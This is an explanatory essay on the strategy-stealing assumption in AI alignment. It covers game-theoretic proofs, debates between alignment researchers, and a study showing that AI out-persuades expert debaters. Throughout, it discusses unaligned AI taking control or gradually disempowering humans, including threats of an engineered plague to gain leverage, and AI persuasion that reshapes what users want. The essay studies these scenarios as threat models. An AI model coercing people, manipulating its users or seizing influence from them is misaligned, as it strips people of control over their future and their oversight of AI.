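# The strategy-stealing assumption: would aligned AI preserve each group's share of influence?

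## What the strategy-stealing assumption says

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. The assumption is that, in the competition for influence over the long-run future, people who have trustworthy AI systems can gather money, computing power or political authority about as well as an AI system with goals of its own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its standard statement in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It has led to a wider hope that aligned AI would let every group of people keep its current share of influence, but that hope needs more premises than the original assumption.

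Christiano began by supposing that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals no human gave it or would endorse, controls the other 1%. One might then hope that, on average over the ways events could turn out, at least 99% of the universe's resources eventually go to things humans like.

Jessica Taylor had already argued for a similar conclusion in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to one, so each payoff is a share of a fixed total. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. To apply the argument to Christiano's case, we can split the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, the same as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred players are in the same position, so each should expect 1% of the future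 and the humans together should expect 99%.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that lets it capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Size here refers more to resources than to headcount.

Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to do with it. An AI trying to fill the universe with paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) already has a use for any resources it gets, while people may need a long time to work out what they want. If people had to decide this before they could compete, the AI would have an advantage that they might not be able to overcome, however clever they were. Money and computing power remove this advantage because people can acquire them now and decide how to use them later.

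Christiano took the term from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. He pictured an aligned AI looking for ways to gain influence with a search procedure as good as its rival's. He did not picture it imitating the rival's moves, which would fail if the rival hid its plans. Even if the AI understood nothing about its user, he thought, it should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that helps with a wide range of long-term goals. On his account, the core of the assumption is that good plans for having a long-term impact translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence.

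### Why it might be true

Christiano's argument starts from a rough picture in which the far future depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences carries in the choice among them. He thought present decisions barely affect which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Colonising space faster would bring more resources within reach, but human decisions change the timetable by decades, while the relevant astronomical events take millions of millennia. He therefore thought that, extinction aside, people mainly affect the far future by changing the relative weight of different preferences.

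Christiano expected this picture to become more accurate with time. Groups that want different things should tend towards efficient outcomes, since an inefficient outcome is by definition one that could be changed to every party's benefit. He noted that bargaining can fail. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory and AI risk, replied that the expectation amounts to saying that coordination is easy in the long run, which it may not be. The objection seems fair, because without some confidence that the parties can strike bargains, it is much less clear that a division of weights determines the future.

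The second half of the case concerns how preferences gain influence. One of the main ways today is that the people who hold them control resources, and strategies for gaining resources look the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and send the profits to a different bank account. Christiano thought the same holds for most ways of gathering resources.

Christiano described two kinds of strategy that are harder to copy. In the first, a person gains influence by working preferentially with people who share their values. Someone else can do the same only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. The second kind involves no flexible influence. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, a skilled member might find a manoeuvre that favors one set of values and has no counterpart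 for any other. The group might be able to prevent this by keeping open the option of setting up a different parliament, but Christiano was unsure whether even that would be enough.

Christiano wrote that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but that it is plausible enough to be a sensible default. He added that someone who found enough ways for it to fail might stop treating it as one. His essay lists eleven, and he considered the most important to be the first, that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it.

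### What Christiano used it for

He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is "a good enough approximation" for people to act as if it were, while they study how it fails. The forum that carries the essay asked readers how likely that judgement is to be right. Of the 23 whose answers it shows, 18 gave less than 50%, and the median was 28%. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the approximation holds, but it does show that the judgement never became a consensus, even among people who find the concept useful.

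The approximation mattered to Christiano because it gives alignment research an easier goal. If strategy-stealing works, researchers need AI that gathers influence for its users as well as an unaligned system could gather it for itself, and that leaves those users able to decide later what to use the influence for. They don't have to work out what humans ultimately value and build that into a machine correctly, as a more ambitious view of alignment would require. Christiano and others worry about the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or the loss of speed or capability from using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, because a large tax would leave human groups competing with worse tools.

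He did not think that humans would have to rely on copying, because a majority can often simply stop a minority from doing harm.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, was puzzled by its starting point. He agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%. But he usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, and in those he expected unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. He suggested that the 99-to-1 division could arise if researchers had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems came about by accident or malice. The argument therefore addresses whether humans would keep a lead once they had one, with little about how they would get it.

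In the comments under the essay, Dai also wrote that the word "assumption" kept making him think of a proposition that one takes as given and reasons from, whereas Christiano seemed to be recommending the goal of doing research to make the proposition true. Dai pointed out that this goal makes sense only if success at strategy-stealing would give people most of what they really want and is not too hard to achieve. Otherwise, people should put their effort elsewhere, for instance into gaining an advantage large enough to keep unaligned AI from arising, or into getting the world's governments to prevent it together.

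Christiano replied that he meant "assumption" in the ordinary sense, as something granted for the purpose of an argument. For example, he might argue that an alignment scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome under a strategy-stealing assumption. He wrote the essay because another argument he was drafting needed the premise. He agreed that the research goal should have a better name but did not propose one. After rereading the essay, Dai accepted that "assumption" made sense given its role in Taylor's argument, though he still thought "goal" or "framework" might be better in the long run.

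Dai then found a second ambiguity in the answer. The assumption as stated is only about influence. An "acceptable outcome" also requires that a similar amount of influence be enough for things to turn out well, and Dai thought that people, himself included, had been conflating the two. Christiano's text uses the narrow reading, under which people could keep all their influence and then use it badly, or have to make some decisions before they know what they want.

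### Aligned with whom

Everything so far depends on what "aligned" means, and Christiano uses the word narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He gave the same definition in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, and called it "intent alignment". It is also called single-single alignment, because it involves one system and one principal, the person or organisation whose wishes the system tries to serve.

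Christiano defines alignment by an AI's motives, and compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. It is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, and could build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

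Alignment also differs from corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the humans in charge of it. The two usually go together, since most people want to be able to correct their AI. But Christiano acknowledged in the discussion of his essay that a system can be aligned without being corrigible, because a person might on reflection prefer such a system.

The most important feature of this definition for questions of power is that H can be anyone. H need not be decent or represent anybody else. A system that tries to do what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator, and one that tries to do what a company wants is aligned with the company, whatever its customers want. Saying that a society's AI is aligned is therefore an incomplete description of that society, because it leaves out how many principals there are, who they are, and how capable each one's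 system is.

### From humans against AI to groups against one another

The original assumption compares humans with unaligned AI. The wider hope, which can be called the share-preservation claim, is that if AI is aligned, each human group can keep its present share of influence relative to the others.

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated Christiano's assumption as the claim that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser can act the same way until the very end, when one of them makes paperclips. Carlsmith also separated labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, they supply the values and the guard supplies the labour. He argued that human labour will become wildly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but that human values might compete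 perfectly well if AI did the labour on their behalf. He then sketched a common picture in which everyone has an extremely competitive AI assistant that makes money, protects its user and brings back resources to spend. If everyone really had such an assistant, it would be natural to conclude that everyone would keep their share of influence. But Carlsmith called the picture weird and in many ways problematic, and used it mainly to isolate a further question about values.

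Christiano's arithmetic does not show that each human group would keep its share of influence. Suppose that one of his 99 human groups ends up with everything the other 98 had. Humans still have 99% in total, and the AI still has 1%. His argument treats the groups as equally effective, but only to reach the human total, which does not depend on how humans divide it. The asymmetry between majorities and minorities also counts against extending the argument to each group. It does not weaken the original case, where humans are the majority, but most human groups are minorities among other humans.

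The share-preservation claim therefore needs premises of its own. Written out, there are five.

1. Influence can be invested. What a group has now must take a form that it can put to work through AI, because a group cannot build on influence that exists only as long as others need its help.
2. Every group has comparable aligned AI, meaning systems of similar quality, in proportion to the group's resources, that try to do what the group wants. A group with weaker systems, or with systems loyal to somebody else, could not find or carry out the strategies its rivals use.
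3. Any strategy can be copied. If even one powerful strategy worked for some groups and had no equivalent for the rest, those groups could outgrow the others however well everyone was advised.
4. People use and heed the AI. It may be an AI adviser, which tells a person what serves their interests, or an AI representative, which acts and bargains for them, and in either case it protects nobody who leaves it idle or overrules its good advice.
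5. Competition does not force people to give up control. A group that had to hand over its decisions for good in order to keep pace would own its share in name while something else determined its use.

The first two premises describe what people start with, the third describes the strategies open to them, and the last two describe what they do during the competition. Alignment in Christiano's sense bears directly only on the second premise, and covers only part of it, since a system can be perfectly aligned with its principal while most people have no such system.

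### Two ways to lose influence

When these premises fail, one possible result is power concentration, in which a small group of humans comes to hold most influence while the rest lose theirs. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a few people with a huge AI workforce could seize control of existing institutions, or grow so rich that the institutions become obsolete. This could happen even if the AI is aligned, because a workforce that reliably does what its owners want would be more useful to them than an unreliable one. The process could also begin outside politics. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* treats economic, military and ideological power as sources that all tend to convert into political power, so a lead in one can become a lead in the others.

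The other outcome is the disempowerment of all humans, in which even the groups that were ahead keep little influence. It could happen suddenly, if unaligned AI took over. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, and humans lose influence without anyone seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as separate risks. It also warns against counting every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since an aligned system might increase a person's effective control over their situation.

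Roughly, the first four premises concern concentration. If they hold for some groups but not others, the favored groups gain at the others' expense. The fifth concerns disempowerment, because even the winners could face competitive pressure to give up control. Disempowerment reduces the humans' 99% in Christiano's opening numbers, which concentration can leave unchanged.

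## The mathematical argument for proportional shares

Strategy-stealing began as a way to prove which player can force a win in a board game. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells on a symmetric board. One player tries to join the top and bottom edges with an unbroken path, and the other tries to join the left and right edges. Exactly one of them will have succeeded once the board is full, so one player must have a strategy that always wins. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1952 that it is the player who moves first.

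Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, give the proof in a few lines. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could claim any cell, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy ever called for a cell they already held, they could claim another cell at random. They would always have the cells the strategy requires plus one more, and an extra cell never hurts in Hex, so they would win. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

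The argument works only if the game is symmetric, so that each player could use the other's strategy, and an extra move is never a disadvantage. In chess, an extra move can be a disadvantage, because in some positions a player would rather pass than move. Modern Go is not symmetric, because the second player usually receives extra points to compensate for moving second.

This proof doesn't show how to win at Hex, because the strategy that the first player "steals" turns out not to exist. Researchers have worked out explicit winning strategies for small boards, but no general one is known. Bodwin and Grossman proved that, for a class of games that includes Hex, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method exists for problems this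 hard. The result applies to the class as a whole and doesn't establish how hard Hex itself is.

Bodwin and Grossman also describe a game that the second player would always win with unlimited computing power but would probably lose in practice. The first player publishes a function that returns yes or no for any input. The second player wins by naming an input that returns yes, and also wins if neither player can name one. But the first player can choose a secret input and use standard cryptography to build a function that returns yes for it, so that nobody else can find the input in a reasonable time. Similarly, a group whose AI is weaker than its rivals' could have a winning move available but be unable to find it.

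### Taylor's theorem for majorities

Taylor's argument covers any number of players, who all act at once and divide a prize. It also involves more literal copying than the Hex proof does, because the majority copies a policy its rival actually has.

In her unit-sum games, each player chooses an action from the same list. The actions and some unknown fact about the world determine the players' shares. The game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions and everyone else keeps theirs, they also swap shares and nobody else's share changes. A coalition's policy can be random, and its members can coordinate, for example by all acting on the same coin toss.

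The formula for symmetry in Taylor's post has a small error, which also appears in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) and *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) both point out the error in the 1986 paper. It makes no difference with two players, but with three or more it makes the condition stricter than intended. The stricter condition would give every player in a unit-sum game the same share whatever anyone did, which would make Taylor's theorem trivial. Her proofs use symmetry in the ordinary sense, so the error doesn't affect them.

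Christiano relied on her Theorem 2, which concerns a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. If the coalition knows the policies of everyone outside it, it can choose a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

To prove this, we treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival with m players. They make up at most 1/k of the total, so the coalition has at least (k−1)m members and can form k−1 teams of m players each. Each team draws its actions at random from the rival's policy, independently of the other teams and of the rival. Any members left over can do what they like.

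There are now k groups of m players, including the rival, and all of them follow the same policy. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share. These shares add up to at most 1, so the rival's expected share is at most 1/k. The coalition gets everything the rival does not, so its expected share is at least (k−1)/k. Any leftover coalition members do not weaken this bound, because their shares are never negative and count toward the coalition's total.

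In Christiano's example there are a hundred players, the rival is a single AI, and k is 100. Suppose the AI would put all its resources into solar power with probability 70% and into nuclear power with probability 30%. Each of the 99 human groups then makes its own random choice with the same odds. Whichever investment turns out to be better, every player had the same chance of choosing it, so the humans can expect their 99% share even if nobody knows which investment is better. For Taylor, the attraction of the result was that a majority of aligned AI systems could do well without accurate beliefs about the world.

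The 99% is an average. If the rules gave the whole prize to one randomly chosen player, the humans would still have an expected share of 99%, but the AI would have a 1% chance of getting everything.

### Why minorities have no guarantee

The theorem requires k to be at least 2, so it applies only to coalitions of at least half the players. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that no similar guarantee could hold for minorities, because in some symmetric games a bare majority can take nearly everything.

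In her example, each of a hundred players names a number from 1 to 1,000. Those who named the most popular number split the total equally, with ties going to the lower number. If 51 players secretly pick a number at random and all name it, their number always wins because they are a majority. An outsider can get a share only by guessing that number, and each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Together, the 49 outsiders can expect less than 0.1% of the total, and a longer list of numbers would bring this arbitrarily close to zero.

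The rules of this game favor no player, since any 51 players could have formed the winning coalition. Even if the outsiders know that the coalition's policy is to choose a number at random, copying that policy doesn't help them, because they need to know which number the coalition chose.

Suppose the hundred players are the AI and the 99 human groups from Christiano's example, and 51 of those groups form the coalition. Humans together get more than 99.9% of the total, so the original argument still holds, but the other 48 human groups get almost nothing. Most real human groups are also minorities. In Taylor's model, the guarantee for humans as a whole does not protect a particular country, religion or political movement.

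Theorem 1 shows only that such games exist, and Taylor gave a reason to doubt that real competition would resemble this game. She thought spying would probably favor the smaller side, so 51 groups might struggle to keep their number secret from the rest. This objection is weaker against Theorem 2, because each team in its proof is only as large as the rival, and its members don't have to coordinate better than the rival's do.

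In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked what a single player needs to secure an equal share on average in a symmetric game with a fixed total, such as multiplayer poker. They found that the opponents must all follow the same strategy and must not change it too fast for the player to learn. If either condition fails, there are games in which no strategy secures an equal share.

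A small game from their paper shows why. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and a player who is alone in their choice loses half a point to each of the others. If the two opponents always choose 1, the third player can learn this and join them. If the opponents switch together without warning, the third player will sometimes be alone. In the reverse game, the player who is alone gains half a point from each of the others. Two opponents can then make the third player lose every time by sticking to different numbers, because the third player always matches one of them and leaves the other alone.

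When both conditions hold, even simple imitation works. Ge and colleagues proved that a player who repeats one opponent's action from the previous round will get close to an equal share on average, as long as the opponents' common strategy changes slowly. They argued that the conditions are realistic for large gaming sites, where opponents are drawn at random from a large pool, so players face much the same mixture of strategies each time. The conditions seem far less realistic for groups competing for influence, which can choose their allies and agree to act differently from one another.

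### Armstrong's colour game

A reader of Taylor's post objected that Theorem 2 might show little more than that a majority never loses a symmetric zero-sum game, in which the players' gains and losses cancel out. Taylor agreed that her result was unsurprising. The reader then withdrew the objection because a majority can lose such a game. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example.

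Five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the less common colour win, and each of the others pays 1 into a pot that the winners split equally. Two players form a pair, and one chooses red and the other blue. The remaining three form a trio and can see the pair's choices before making their own.

If the whole trio chooses blue, there are four blue players and one red. The four blue players pay 1 each, and the red player, who belongs to the pair, collects 4. The pair's blue member paid 1 of that, so the pair gains 3 and the trio loses 3.

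The trio does better by splitting. If two of its members choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blue players and two red, so the blue players pay 3 in total and each red player collects 1.5. The pair has one player of each colour, so it collects 1.5 and pays 1, a net gain of 0.5. The trio collects 1.5 and pays 2, a net loss of 0.5. The trio's other options are the same with the colours reversed, so it always loses at least 0.5.

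Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5 turns the payoffs into shares. When the trio splits, each of the two winners gets half of the total. The pair and the trio have one winner each, so the trio has 60% of the players but only 50% of the total.

Taylor's theorem still holds here. Since 60% is more than half but less than two-thirds, the largest k that fits is 2, and the theorem guarantees the trio 50%. Two members of the trio can copy the pair by choosing different colours, but the third has no partner.

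Armstrong extended the game to a rival of any size, with as many colours as the rival has members. The majority falls short of its proportional share only when some members are left over after it divides into teams of the rival's size. A rival with 100 players could limit a majority of 199 to half of the total, although that majority has almost two-thirds of the players. So Taylor's guarantee is the best possible without further assumptions about the game. But the shortfall is small for large majorities. Against a rival with 3 players out of 200, the majority has 98.5% of the players and a guarantee of about 98.48%. When the rival is a single player, nobody is left over, so the guarantee in the 99-to-1 case is exactly proportional.

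The example is more damaging to the share-preservation claim, which concerns each group separately. Armstrong pointed out that two members of the trio could privately agree to choose different colours and share the result. Each of the two pairs then gains 0.5, and the fifth player loses 1 with either colour. In shares, each pair has 50% and the fifth player has nothing. That player had the same options as everyone else, but without a partner could not have avoided the loss, even with a perfect adviser and full knowledge of the others' plans.

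### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2 applies to a real competition only if the rules are symmetric, the majority knows its rival's policy, and an action means the same thing whoever takes it. The members of the majority must also stay together, and the total the sides are fighting over must be fixed, which rules out a war that destroys much of it.

The theorem depends mostly on symmetry, which means that a human group that does what the AI does will get what the AI gets. This is very close to the strategy-stealing assumption itself, so the theorem can't be evidence that the assumption is true. Taylor proved that if something like the assumption holds, a large majority can keep roughly its share.

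The majority also has to know how its rival will act, or at least the probability of each action. It could do without this knowledge if there were finitely many actions and it knew exactly how they turned into shares. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about two-sided contests, it would then have a single random policy that guaranteed the same share against any rival policy. But it would need the accurate picture of the world that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

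An experiment by Ge and colleagues shows how a player can go wrong if it doesn't use information about its opponents. In their three-player game, two opponents chose 1 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise, so the best reply was always to choose 1. An algorithm that learned by playing against these opponents found this reply in all 100 runs. The researchers also tested programs that learned by playing against copies of themselves, as several of the strongest game-playing AI systems have done. Depending on the version, these programs settled on 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, even when they started from the opponents' actual strategy. The researchers designed the game to bring out this failure, so the figures don't show how common it is elsewhere.

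Taylor herself raised the problem of what counts as an action. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on one's position. An AI next to an unclaimed mineral deposit may start digging, but a group a thousand miles away can't copy it by digging where they are. They would have to copy something more general, such as a method for finding and claiming the nearest good deposit. Taylor therefore suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources. She added that it is not obvious how to read another agent's policy this way, and left the question open.

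Christiano's version avoids some of this difficulty, because his aligned AI looks for its own strategies and does not have to interpret its rival's. We could fit this into Taylor's model by treating the search procedure as the action. Symmetry would then require the same procedure to work equally well for every group, wherever it started. That is a strong premise, and for groups in very different positions it is close to what the argument was meant to prove.

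In *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), Shawn Hu noted that the board-game argument does not strictly apply to competition over the future, which is not a two-player, turn-based game. Taylor's theorems fit the case better, but Hu thought them weaker than the lesson people draw from them, that coalitions can use public knowledge to gain power roughly in proportion to their size. Theorem 1 concerns a very specific game, and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. Hu concluded that these results do not give Christiano's model particularly strong support. That seems right, and they support the share-preservation claim even less, since it covers the minorities that Theorem 2 leaves out.

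Hu still found the idea useful as a source of intuition. Success in a contest often depends on one obviously valuable resource, so nobody has to steal a strategy to know what to pursue. In the video game StarCraft, the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run, and in many simple economic models the largest of several similar firms ends up with a monopoly because its costs are lower. Both examples support the view that an early advantage in resources tends to last. But they also count against proportional shares, because the player or firm with the advantage ends up with everything. A group that began such a contest with 30% of the resources would have no reason to expect 30% at the end.

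## When a rival's strategy cannot be copied

A group that gains resources more slowly than its rivals will eventually have almost none of the total, even if it keeps getting richer. The unsigned essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who has $100 and hands half of it to a competing firm by mistake. The investor can double their money every year, but the firm can triple its own. The investor has 40% of the combined wealth after one year, less than 12% after five, and under 2% after ten, although their own $50 has grown to more than $51,000. A smaller difference in growth has the same effect over a longer period. At 5% and 6% a year, the slower one would take about 410 years to fall to 2%.

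The investor could avoid this by copying the firm's strategy, but only if they understand it and can carry it out. The firm may keep its strategy secret. Even if the investor knows that the firm makes its money by training a machine learning model on financial data, they can't do the same without competent engineers.

More of one ability can make up for less of the other. With the firm's code and data, the investor could run the same program without good engineers. A very capable investor might not need to know anything about the firm, because the instruction to make as much money as possible would be enough. Christiano's argument relies on this kind of capability. But in most of the eleven failures he lists, people could understand the rival's strategy and still be unable or unwilling to carry it out.

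The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who reviewed Christiano's essay, wrote that the eleven failures felt like a "grab-bag of considerations" and wanted to know what they had in common. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden sorted them by cause: some goals are easier to pursue than others, the groups are not competing over a fixed total, and people want things besides long-term influence. For the claim that aligned AI would preserve each group's share of influence, it also matters whether each failure would still occur if every human group had aligned AI.

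### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai thought many of the eleven failures arose because people make mistakes about how to get what they want, and an AI that defers to them will act on those mistakes. An AI with its own goal doesn't have this problem and can exploit other people's errors. Dai concluded that respecting a user's wishes is fundamentally in tension with competing successfully in the long run. One of the mistakes he had in mind was failing to understand a subtle strategy. If an AI did only what its user could understand, it could never copy a strategy too subtle for that user.

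Christiano replied that a user's wishes could be broad. The user might ask an AI to make money and keep them in control of the resulting company and its profits, or simply to acquire influence that they can use later, rather than just to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI can probably satisfy wishes like that safely, but doing so won't let it outcompete a superhuman planner. Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow wishes in mind when he argued that the AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive.

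Christiano answered that the narrow wishes belonged to steps in a training method. The AI that people ended up using would know as much as an unaligned AI about which resources are valuable, and it would serve its user's "preferences-on-reflection", roughly what they would want if they thought it through. A user may not know which resources will matter in fifty years, but on reflection they would want their AI to collect the right ones. Christiano thought that keeping people in control had to work the same way. People may be unable to tell whether they still control a complicated situation, so an AI trying to keep them in control can't rely only on their current beliefs.

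This reply explains how an aligned AI could compete, but the result depends on the AI's judgement of what its user would want. Issa Rice, another commenter, noted that people disagree with their more reflective selves about many things, which is why they reflect. A user might therefore be unhappy with an AI that served their reflective preferences. Dai added that the AI would have to learn how to work out someone's considered views and would have to start from the right person. He thought neither was obviously easy. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said he expected people to fail mainly by not achieving this. He also thought people might want to insist on being able to correct their AI, even if they would not choose this on reflection, because it would make the system more robust. That seems sensible, but it would restore some of the handicap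 that Dai described.

Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to an AI that plays to win. Christiano expected less trouble, because a user who thought other agents were gathering more useful resources would want their own AI to gather the same ones. The two did not resolve this disagreement.

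The tension also affects competition between human groups. Even if two groups had equally capable AI that tried equally hard to help, a group whose AI followed the group's considered interests could outgrow one whose AI followed instructions literally.

### Goals that are easier to serve

Christiano worried most that misaligned AI would prevent people from copying a rival's strategy. If every smart AI ended up wanting to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but useless for everyone else. By definition, this problem does not arise between human groups that all have aligned AI, but it could return if some of them chose not to use it. Christiano worried that even after researchers understand alignment, people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

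A milder version of this problem also affects aligned systems, as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). Christiano's assumption compares different agents in the world, while Hubinger treats strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI system, or of the procedure for training it. A system has this property if it is equally good at pursuing any goal people might give it.

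To define this precisely, Hubinger needed to measure how well a system pursues a goal. We can rank all the actions it might take from best to worst for that goal, give simpler ones more weight, and choose at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth or thousandth. The smaller the fraction, the better the choice tends to be. If a random choice from the top fraction q does as well as the system, the system's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂(q). A system that matches a random choice from the top 1/1,024 therefore has a power of 10 bits.

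A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if the standard deviation of the AI's power, measured in bits, is small across all the goals we might want it to pursue. Suppose a system has 10 bits of power when someone asks it to raise profits, but only 3 bits when they ask it to make the world better. Its actions toward the second goal would then be no better than a random choice from the top eighth of those available. The measure is based on how actions rank, not how much each one achieves, so it lets us compare an easy goal with a hard one. Hubinger had earlier proposed a very similar property called "value-neutrality".

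Hubinger's example is an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably also wants other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. The AI tries to do whatever he asks, but it is much better at making money than at serving his other values, because money is easier to measure. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values would lose out in the long run. He might also see the danger and do it anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. Hubinger thought that training methods at the time favored goals that were easy to measure.

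The same bias could change the balance between groups. A company that wants profit and a religious community that wants its members to live well might each have the same AI. If the AI is better at raising profits than at helping people live well, the company gains more from it. The community could tell its AI to concentrate on making money and leave the decision about how to use it for later. Christiano's emphasis on flexible influence amounts to this advice, which would work as long as money could later buy what the community cares about.

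Christiano thought that institutions could create a similar problem. If large organisations are more effective when they aim for measurable targets, a society may end up pursuing those targets even if few people value them. He was not very worried, because he thought institutions were weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any individual, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends. Companies behave badly mostly because influential people want them to make money, and bureaucracies that no longer serve anyone are poor at defending themselves. But he also wrote that he would be more concerned about institutions if AI alignment were not an issue. The share-preservation claim is about that situation, and the problem would affect any group that must act through large organisations.

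Simple goals may also make it easier to cooperate. Agents whose values are easy to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together, while people who don't yet know what they want would have to agree on how to govern whatever they jointly produced. Christiano imagined several unaligned AIs that jointly held 1% of the world's resources forming a very efficient coalition, while humans could not form 99 equally efficient ones. In principle, a human movement with a clear doctrine could have the same advantage over everyone else, though he thought this unlikely to become a major force.

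Christiano suggested several ways for people with uncertain goals to cooperate. They could divide what they produce fairly, or vote to block certain uses of it. They could also pool their resources and hold a lottery in which the winner controls everything. Each group's chance of winning would be proportional to what it put in, so its expected share would stay the same. But a lottery preserves shares only on average, because every group except the winner loses its influence. Christiano suggested that the groups could reduce this loss by bargaining over how to use the resources before they knew who would win.

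### Killing or persuading the user

An AI that only wants paperclips has no reason to keep people alive, but an aligned AI does, because people want to live and may need to survive long enough to work out what they want and tell their AI. Christiano pointed out that an unaligned AI could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People could also threaten to attack the complicated infrastructure that machines need. As an extreme defence, an aligned AI could put its users in cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thought this would work, but that most people would hate a world in which it was necessary. He expected that it almost certainly would not be necessary.

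Between human groups, the danger is more evenly shared because everybody needs food and protection from disease. One group could still gain an advantage if it had a vaccine that others lacked, or if its leaders cared less about how many of their own people died.

A rival can also persuade an AI's user to want something different. If the AI is trying to do whatever the user wants, this changes what the AI does. Christiano wrote that people could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. He thought this might be harder to accept than physical isolation, because many people would stay away from dangerous places but few would cut themselves off from everyone else.

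Persuasion would be a more serious problem if some values were easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined that it might be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of a subtler set of values. The simple ideology's followers could then grow by persuasion in a way that nobody else could copy. This would happen between human groups whether or not they had aligned AI, and Christiano thought it mattered more than human fragility because it could begin before AI became powerful. He was unsure how much of it to count as a loss, since people often approve of having changed their minds after a good argument. He would not say the same of an argument found by having a computer search for whatever persuades people.

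There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The figures below show how much further each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than the control conversation did.

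| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their conversations. The debaters then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve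 by a statistically significant amount.

This was close to a direct test of strategy-stealing. The debaters could see the AI's strategy in detail but couldn't write fast enough to carry it out. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive each group was, although this alone can't show that the extra claims caused the difference.

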